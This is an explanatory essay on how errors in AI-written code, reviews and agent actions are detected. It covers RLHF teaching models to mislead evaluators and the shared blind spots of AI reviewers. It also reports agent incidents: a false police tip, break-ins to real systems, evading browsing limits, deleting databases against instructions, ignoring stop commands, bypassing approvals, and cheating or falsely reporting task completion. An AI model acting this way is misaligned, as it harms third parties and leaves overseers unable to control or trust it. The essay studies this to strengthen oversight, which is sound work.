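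The comparison is probably biased in favor of the human programmers, because other people may already have reviewed and corrected code in a published project, while nobody had corrected the models' code. All three models are also much weaker than current ones, so the counts are a poor guide to the code that AI writes today.

Static analysis finds only faults that break a general rule. It would probably pass the billing function in *Looks Fine to Me* that ignored refunds, since nothing in the code shows that refunds matter. An automated test would catch the omission if someone had thought to include a refund in it. A human reader would catch it by knowing how the business works and noticing that refunds were missing.

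### Packages and articles that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. AI models sometimes name a package that has never existed. People mistype package names but seldom invent them, because they normally learn a name by finding or using the package. Cotroneo and colleagues mention invented libraries as one reason defect categories designed around human mistakes may not suit AI code. Their own comparison excluded packaging defects, a category that would probably include invented packages.

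An invented package name can easily fool a reader, since it tends to look like the names of real packages. If the registry has no package of that name, the installation fails and exposes the error. But if an attacker registers the name and uploads malicious code under it, the installation succeeds and doesn't expose the error. An organisation that lets its programmers install only packages from an approved list would still catch the error.

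Invented citations are similar, except that a false reference doesn't stop a paper from being printed. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and reported more than 100 invented citations (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). According to Fortune (2026), the company had earlier found 50 in papers under review for another AI conference, ICLR, where peer reviewers had missed them. ICLR then hired GPTZero to check future submissions. The company profits from such findings, but anyone can check them by looking up whether the cited articles exist.

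### Optimisation for approval

Some AI errors are hard to notice because of the way developers train the models. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows:

1. People judge a model's answers, for example by marking them right or wrong or by choosing the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements.
3. They repeatedly adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

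If the people in step 1 overlook a kind of error, the reward model learns to score answers containing it as highly as correct answers. Training then removes the errors people notice and leaves the others or makes them more common. This optimisation for approval can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and makes 20 obvious errors and 20 inconspicuous ones. Its reviewers approve every correct answer, catch 90% of the obvious errors and catch 40% of the inconspicuous ones. They therefore approve 74 answers, of which 14 are wrong. Suppose training doesn't help the model answer more questions correctly, but makes every obvious error inconspicuous. The reviewers now approve 84 answers, of which 24 are wrong, so a developer who looked only at the approval rate would mistakenly conclude that the model had improved.

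The example assumes that the model can't learn to answer the 40 questions correctly, so it can gain approval on them only by making wrong answers look better. When a model can learn the right answer, training for approval should also make it more accurate, because reviewers usually approve correct work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different source of human judgement. They then asked 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

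| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgements of answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to harder questions. The evaluators didn't become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on each of the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

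In both the programming and reading tasks, training removed cues that evaluators could use to detect wrong answers. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators liked to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often in its arguments.

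The experiment's design partly explains the programming result. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests of its problem. They had seen that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, and this reward matched the evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Still, it isn't surprising that this reward taught the model to pass simple tests. The reading results don't have this weakness.

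Both models were tiny by current standards, and three minutes is very little time for a long passage, so we can't assume the percentages hold for experts who check current models without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, for instance by requiring a program to pass every test, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The weak reward therefore explains the effect better than the training method does.

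AI systems can make the judgements instead of people, but more recent studies have found that style can influence them too. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model scientific papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite each paper once, with no training. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the science was the same.

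*PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the false numbers, but the scores hardly fell. The study concludes that the AI reviewers noticed the errors and didn't penalise them. However, a review can repeat a false number in its summary without treating it as false, so the reviewers may not have noticed the errors. Either way, a developer who used these scores as a reward to train a writing system would barely penalise it for getting its numbers wrong.

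### Whether AI reviewers catch what people miss

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers reported that AI critics could help people find faults in AI-written code. The same year, Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested such aids on errors that mislead people. Many newer tests use planted errors in scientific papers.

Human reviewers do poorly when tested with planted errors. In a trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 221 reviewers for a medical journal found on average two of the eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript, and 16% found none. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials with planted flaws, such as a faulty method of assigning patients at random, and found about 27% of the flaws.

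A team led by Ruslan Rust gave the 2008 reports to 15 AI models, which found between 53% and 96% of the flaws, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The old reports might have been in the models' training data, so the team also tested the models on trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of flaw. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% of the flaws in the 2026 trials, according to Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Two other AI models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key.

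The gap between 27% and 96% is too large to dismiss, though the conditions probably weren't equal. The human reviewers didn't know that the reports contained planted flaws, and they had other work to do.

Other tests have produced very different catch rates. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automatic checks on studies that evaluate public policies.

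| Errors planted in | AI reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Conference submissions | Two older open models | 12% |
| Journal articles | Four current models | 17% to 60.5% |
| Psychology papers | Current models and two commercial tools | 30% to 71% |
| Clinical-trial reports from 2008 | 15 current models | 53% to 96% |
| Policy evaluations | Best model of July 2026 | 99% |

Progress in AI explains part of the spread. On the policy studies, the best models caught about 30% of errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July, one model caught 99%, but on papers with a single planted error. Hamroun's models were also current, yet the weakest missed 83% of the flaws. The prompt also seems to matter. The two older models caught 22% of the errors instead of 12% after the researchers added one sentence telling them to verify the paper. Hamroun asked for an ordinary review,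 which lets a model focus on other things.

Litvak concedes that planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. There is good evidence on real errors in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, run by the research group Epoch AI, that developers use to test their models. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review found serious errors that earlier human checking had missed, and flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then went through the set, revised 135 of its 350 problems and removed 12, according to the notes in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

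AI-written mathematics also needs review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking system that runs on leading AI models. The system found a substantial mistake in each of eleven AI-generated papers that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

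Whole reviews are harder to compare than error counts because someone has to decide what makes a review good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had rated highly. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points on 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*. In the other, two cardiology editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria.

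### False alarms

A reviewer that objected to everything would catch every planted error, so a catch rate means little without a rate of false alarms. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Hamroun had the same four models review the original articles, which had already passed editorial review at leading journals, and 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Some of those articles surely have real flaws, but one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so at least one must have misjudged many of them.

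In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers judged whether short programs were correct. They accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs, a far smaller share than people accepted in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 16.0% of the correct programs, while the share of faulty programs they accepted barely changed.

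False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 programs were faulty, these reviewers would reject nearly all 10 along with about 105 correct ones. A programmer who got about ten false alarms for every real fault might well start to dismiss the reviewers' warnings, as doctors dismiss drug alerts. A better code-writing model would make this worse, because real faults would become rarer while false alarms stayed about as common.

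### What AI reviewers tend to overlook

Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. An omission leaves no false statement to examine, so a reviewer has to know what ought to be there to notice it.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of changes to the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of the AI's, while formatting accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%, respectively. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the whole project. The best of the three raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed.

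That figure is so low partly because the scoring was strict, requiring the same concern, in the same direction, with a supporting quotation. Instruction files also differ from program code in that whether a project needs a certain rule depends on what its programmers want, which cannot be fully determined by reading the files.

In scientific papers, AI reviewers have more trouble with claims in the text than with formal results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open language models, reports a test of 11 models on 200 mathematics papers with 717 known issues. On average, the models found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar difference between human and AI reviewers. People wrote 39% of all the comments in its sample but 80% of those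 about a paper as a whole, such as a complaint that it contained little new. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on technical details.

AI reviewers also divide their attention differently from people. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), the latest GPT and Claude models direct more than half of their criticisms at a paper's appendix, the supplementary material that human reviewers usually weigh less heavily. This could be useful, since an error in an appendix may otherwise go unnoticed for years. But an editor who counts criticisms without checking where they come from might reject a sound paper over minor points.

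### When checkers miss the same errors

If people and AI systems overlook different errors, an organisation can gain a lot by using both. How much it gains from any second checker depends on how far the two checkers' misses overlap. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is then:

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

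The first term is the share that both would miss if they erred independently, and the second adds the effect of shared blind spots. (When both checkers miss the same share, r equals the error consistency κ used to compare people with image classifiers.)

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent (r = 0), 4% of errors get past both, so the second checker catches 80% of what the first missed. If r is 0.5, 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, get past both, and the second catches only 40% of what the first missed. A much worse second checker can therefore be more useful if its misses are less correlated with the first's. One that missed 40% of errors, independently of the first, would leave 8% undetected.

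AI checkers often miss the same issues. In the test of mathematics papers, the average model found roughly half of the 717 issues. If 11 such models had missed issues independently, fewer than one issue would be expected to escape them all, but 72 did. Some of the overlap must come from issues that are hard for any checker, but whatever the cause, a person relying on the checks would not be alerted to those 72 issues.

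The overlap can also come from the material that the checkers receive. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched American companies' annual reports for the financial limits that lenders impose on them. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full. The study estimates that all four systems missed the same one in eight of the reports that stated such a limit. If their errors were independent, each system would have to miss about 60% of these reports to produce that result. In the 16 shared misses that the study examined, the systems had never simply overlooked a clause they had been given. If the relevant passage never reached them, adding a fifth model at the same point would not have helped.

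Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers also write alike. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR submissions and found that two AI reviews of the same paper had an average text similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. Part of this similarity is stylistic. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The AI reviewers' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Good reviewers would also agree with each other, so this correlation doesn't prove that the AI reviewers share errors, but it does mean that a second AI review adds less information than an independent one would.

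*THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the largest comparison of this kind, by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues. Eight models from different developers reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Combined, the eight models' reviews still omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

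Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to people's. The researchers also asked nine AI systems to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human reviews. An editor who saw nine identical verdicts would have little reason to suspect a problem.

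One proof described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* shows how repeated checks by related systems can give false reassurance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro corrected it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three times and raised no objection. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. OSVerify also runs on leading AI models, so using a different checking procedure may matter as much as using a different model.

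Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they consult the same AI. Baumann and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. The share of criticisms from appendices has also risen in recent human reviews, to 27.6%, which suggests that some reviewers repeat criticisms generated by a model. An editor with one human review and one AI review may then have two versions of the same opinion.

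Disagreement between checkers is a useful sign of error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI checker compared AI-written medical answers with the official guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 statements that it had accepted and found five wrong. All five errors were easy to miss, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A second AI judge had rejected three of the five. Accepted statements on which the two AI judges disagreed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a random selection. Both rates are rough because they rest on only five errors, but the gap is wide enough to justify sending disputed statements to a person first.

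### Agreement with people and correctness

Wei and colleagues measured how many human criticisms the models repeated, but did not check whether those criticisms were right. Their main measure also gives a model no credit for finding a real weakness that people missed. A panel that found every real flaw and ignored every mistaken human criticism would still appear to have left many weaknesses unmentioned.

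Human reviewers repeat each other's criticisms even less often. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) pooled the concerns that reviewers raised about ICLR papers and measured what share of them one further review covered. A GPT model covered 52% and another human reviewer 27%. The GPT model covered more partly because it wrote more, with a median of 36 concerns per review against 11 for people, and the difference largely disappeared after adjusting for length. The 33% to 47% that Wei's panel left out shows that eight AI reviewers together still don't replace a varied group of human reviewers, but by this standard it is no sign that AI reviewers are worse than people.

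Researchers often grade AI judges against a single label that combines several people's opinions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that this can make the AI appear to match or surpass people when the people disagreed among themselves. Agreement between AI judges doesn't guarantee that they are right either. In a test mentioned in the study of annual reports, two AI models judged whether 100 passages had kept their meaning. They agreed on 86 passages, but on six of those both human experts had chosen a different answer. The experts disagreed with each other on 17 of the 100.

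A better standard is one that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, such as a planted error, a complete set of tests or a computer-checked proof. Without one, people's answers may be the best standard available, but they can be wrong in the same places as the work under review. Before FrontierMath was corrected, an AI reviewer that always agreed with the people who wrote and checked the problems would have approved all 147 faulty problems.

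## AI agents in laboratories and on the live internet

A reviewer can examine AI-written code or text once it is finished, but an AI agent's work is harder to examine. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that takes in information from its environment, reasons about it with some independence, and acts towards goals a user has set. An agent may run programs, operate an instrument, fill in forms or spend money, and it may take hundreds of steps between reports to its user.

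Errors in those steps may not be visible in the final report. Suppose an agent has to improve a forecasting program, and it tests the new version only on the data where that version does well. The score in its report is genuine, and only the log shows that the agent left out the rest of the data. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents that scored their own work inflated their results in this way. It also cites a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who found that failures in AI-run research were often hard to detect from the final paper, and that auditors did much better with the full log and the code. In another study it cites, most papers that leading agents wrote about open research problems reported results that didn't match the agents' logs.

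Some errors also take effect before a user has any output to review. For example, an agent may already have deleted files by the time the user reads its report that it tidied a folder.

### X-ray experiments with a complete log

Luthra and colleagues kept every message from three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. One scientist and five AI agents used an X-ray beam to map thin films of tiny crystals, in sessions totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four subordinate agents. One ran the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next, and one charted the results as they came in. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

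Afterwards, a newer Claude model went through the messages and listed 392 corrections, which are points where somebody showed that an earlier statement or action was wrong. For each one, it identified who introduced the error, who first caught it and who fixed it. The table covers the errors that the subordinate agents introduced.

| Session | Errors | Caught by the same agent | By the lead agent | By another subordinate agent | By the scientist |
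|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 3 (12%) |
| 2 | 64 | 14 | 31 | 11 | 8 (12%) |
| 3 | 57 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 15 (26%) |

These percentages are the scientist's share of the errors that somebody caught. They aren't catch rates, because the number of uncaught errors is unknown. Nor does the 12% mean that the scientist overlooked the other 88%, since an agent may have caught those errors before the scientist had a chance to notice them. The rise to 26% in the third session could be due to chance, since it amounts to seven more catches than in the second. It could also reflect the work's shift from setting up the system to interpreting data.

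The scientist mostly caught errors that were visible in the results or that took knowledge of the physics to recognize. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of two crystal structures. In another, an agent had calculated crystal orientations where the data contained no valid signal.

In the most instructive case, a setting allowed measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that it was correct. The scientist then noticed on a chart that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05 mm grid, and the agent responsible found that its program had never applied the setting. Agents tended to look for problems in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made sense. A human programmer could have made any of these errors.

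The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

The scientist could not have read everything the agents wrote. The agents produced about 6.6 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with the scientist's 18,000. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 1,600 words a minute for 50 hours, several times faster than most people read. The charts gave the scientist a practical way to check the work without reading the messages.

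The audit itself contains errors. Two OpenAI models checked its account of all 392 corrections, and one confirmed 84% and the other 79%. A human checker confirmed 18 of 21. The study involved only one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform, and Luthra and colleagues warn that its findings may not apply to other teams.

### Why errors in AI-run safety research may be harder to spot

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents, with each generation helping to establish whether the next is safe. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that even if the agents are not covertly pursuing a hidden goal (scheming), they could produce a convincing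 safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Bowkis and his colleagues start from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people often judge wrongly. For instance, researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. They have to test it in safer situations and judge how much those tests reveal. Human researchers get such judgements wrong too, but the group gives five reasons why AI errors would be harder to find.

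One is optimisation for approval, which made wrong answers harder to spot in Wen and colleagues' experiments with small language models.

Agents may also make "alien mistakes" that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it can tell that it is being tested and may behave better. Bowkis and his colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, which is debatable, since programmers learn to give files descriptive names. Once somebody has thought of the mistake, it is also easy to prevent, because a program can rename every file before the test. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test by its style.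 That would be harder to prevent, and few reviewers would think to check for it.

The example is hypothetical, and the evidence on whether AI errors are unlike human errors is mixed. In LeGris and colleagues' puzzle study, people and models made similar kinds of mistakes but tended to make them on different puzzles.

Another reason is that agents built from the same model are likely to make correlated errors. Suppose a new agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten research papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and count as only one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. A reader who treated those ten papers as independent would be far too confident that the agent wasn't scheming, even if every paper was correct about its own results.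 The studies in which AI reviewers missed the same errors make this one of the better-supported reasons.

The problem is worse because agents can write papers faster than people can check them. Reviewers may hurry, and a safety assessment may draw on so many papers that nobody can work out which ones share an assumption. The Brookhaven log shows how quickly even five agents can produce more than a person can read.

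Finally, the argument that a very advanced system is safe might depend on concepts that people can't understand, so they would be unable to find errors in it. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and the paper gives no present-day example.

The paper also cites developers' tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents can misrepresent their work, but not that reviewers miss it, and Bowkis and his colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in AI-run alignment research than in human research, so the paper's central claim is still a prediction.

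Human review is a weak standard, and the best AI reviewers have found far more of the flaws planted in clinical-trial reports than people did. AI reviewers might therefore catch more than enough extra errors to make up for the strange ones. But each planted flaw had a known right answer, and it is less clear that AI reviewers would do as well on questions where experts disagree.

Agents leave a much fuller record than people do. An auditor can read what an agent tried and abandoned, and can often rerun the experiment. This helps a great deal in detecting errors such as selective testing, but less in detecting a mistaken assumption that every agent shares, because nothing in the log would look out of place.

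The most important disagreement is over whether developers can safely learn from mistakes. In most sciences later work exposes earlier errors, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw. A developer could reply that it releases systems in stages and limits what they can do, so bad behaviour should show up while the harm is still small. This approach has worked reasonably well so far. Bowkis and his colleagues answer that misbehaviour in today's models is often easy to see, partly because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning, and that methods tested on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. If they are right, catching small failures early would offer less protection than it seems to.

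A proposed experiment could settle part of the question. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Because the first team would know how many errors it had hidden, the experiment would measure the fraction that the second team found.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI agent that Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). One of those pages described the murder and had a form for people with information.

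The model wrote that it might know something about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

People also send false tips to the police, usually for attention or revenge or because they are mistaken. Hardly anyone would invent a witness account because filling in the form seemed a suitable exercise, so the cause was unfamiliar. But the tip itself was vague and ordinary, and an officer reading it would have had little reason to suspect that a machine had written it.

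Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police department's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no officer read it. This prevented a wasted investigation, but also meant that nobody outside Anthropic was likely to discover what had happened.

Anthropic's test logs contained a record of the tip from the start. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, but the company then took nine days to tell the police.

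In July, after searching its logs for other problems, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and was installed on 15 real systems.

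The search for such cases shows how hard it is to find errors in logs after the fact. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious.

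Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The two findings are consistent, because the company considers the tip much less severe than a break-in. But a search for the worst errors can easily miss a smaller one that still matters to the people affected, in this case a victim's family and the police.

### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had introduced a real-time check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects this, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than reading logs afterwards, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because that model was supposed to be on the internet and was using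 an ordinary web form.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its browsing tool. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

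Anthropic called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from completing a task, instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit that description very well, since no instruction prevented the model from submitting the form. The model apparently didn't distinguish a form for murder witnesses from one for, say, restaurant reviews. Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make persistence less likely, but training a model to stop when it meets a restriction wouldn't necessarily teach it to make that distinction.

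The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This restriction would have prevented the tip, regardless of what the model understood about murder inquiries. But a model may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one, so Anthropic may learn less about what its agents will do when customers use them.

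### How failures change with less supervision

Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents in two public databases of AI failures. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or watched. They identified 12 types of failure and found all 12 at both levels. The table shows six of them, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. An incident can appear in more than one row.

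| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The error was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
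| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| The agent used permissions beyond their original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

The same type of failure tends to have different consequences when the agent acts alone. At low autonomy, an unnoticed error is usually a mistake in something a person reads. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the agent can deploy the error directly. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

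The largest difference in the table is in errors that people saw too late. A coding agent working on a routine task deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, and its backups, in about nine seconds. A person watching the screen could have understood what was happening and still been unable to prevent it.

An overseer can fail to stop an agent even when there is time to intervene. A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent begin to delete her email in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

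Errors can also affect people who have never used the agent. While exploring what a booking system would let it do, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, it couldn't restore the person's place. Likewise, neither the police nor the victim's family in the case of the Philadelphia tip had any part in the test.

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these numbers, because the databases contain only what somebody reported. This especially affects the row on unnoticed errors, since an error that nobody discovers can't be reported. The lower figure for high-autonomy agents (16% against 25%) is therefore not evidence that people notice more of these agents' errors. The search also missed some relevant cases. The researchers found 23 in a sample of 280 records that it had not selected, which suggests that it missed about 230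 overall. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

### Approval steps and limits on agents

Requiring an agent to ask before it acts can work for a few important decisions, but an agent that asks constantly will produce the approval fatigue that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi described. An agent may also have enough access to skip the approval step. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Changes to live systems normally required two people to sign off, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. It deleted the system to rebuild it, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

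If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, they would make fewer requests, but somebody would have to know which actions are irreversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token issued for managing internet domains. Apparently nobody had realised that the token also allowed its user to delete the company's data.

Instructions are a weak safeguard too. An agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. As Wang and colleagues point out, a prohibition in a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against other requests. A limit in the surrounding software is more dependable. If an agent's account has no permission to delete a database, the agent can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

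Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on an agent's long record without trouble, because people watch an agent less closely the more often it works well, and permissions from earlier tasks tend to stay in place. They recommend giving users more controls between letting an agent run freely and switching it off, and designing actions so that users can reverse them. Reversibility seems more valuable, because it doesn't require anyone to notice an error within nine seconds and it helps equally with familiar and unfamiliar errors. However, some actions have effects in the outside world that users can't undo, such as sending a tip to the police.

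More general frameworks for oversight also appeared in 2026. One, by Gaube and colleagues, lists what an overseer needs in order to stop an error. In the case of the false tip, Anthropic's staff had the knowledge and authority to stop the test, but nobody was looking at the log. Organisations can use the framework to find such gaps before putting an agent into service. It can't predict what share of errors an overseer will catch, so they still have to measure that.

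### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

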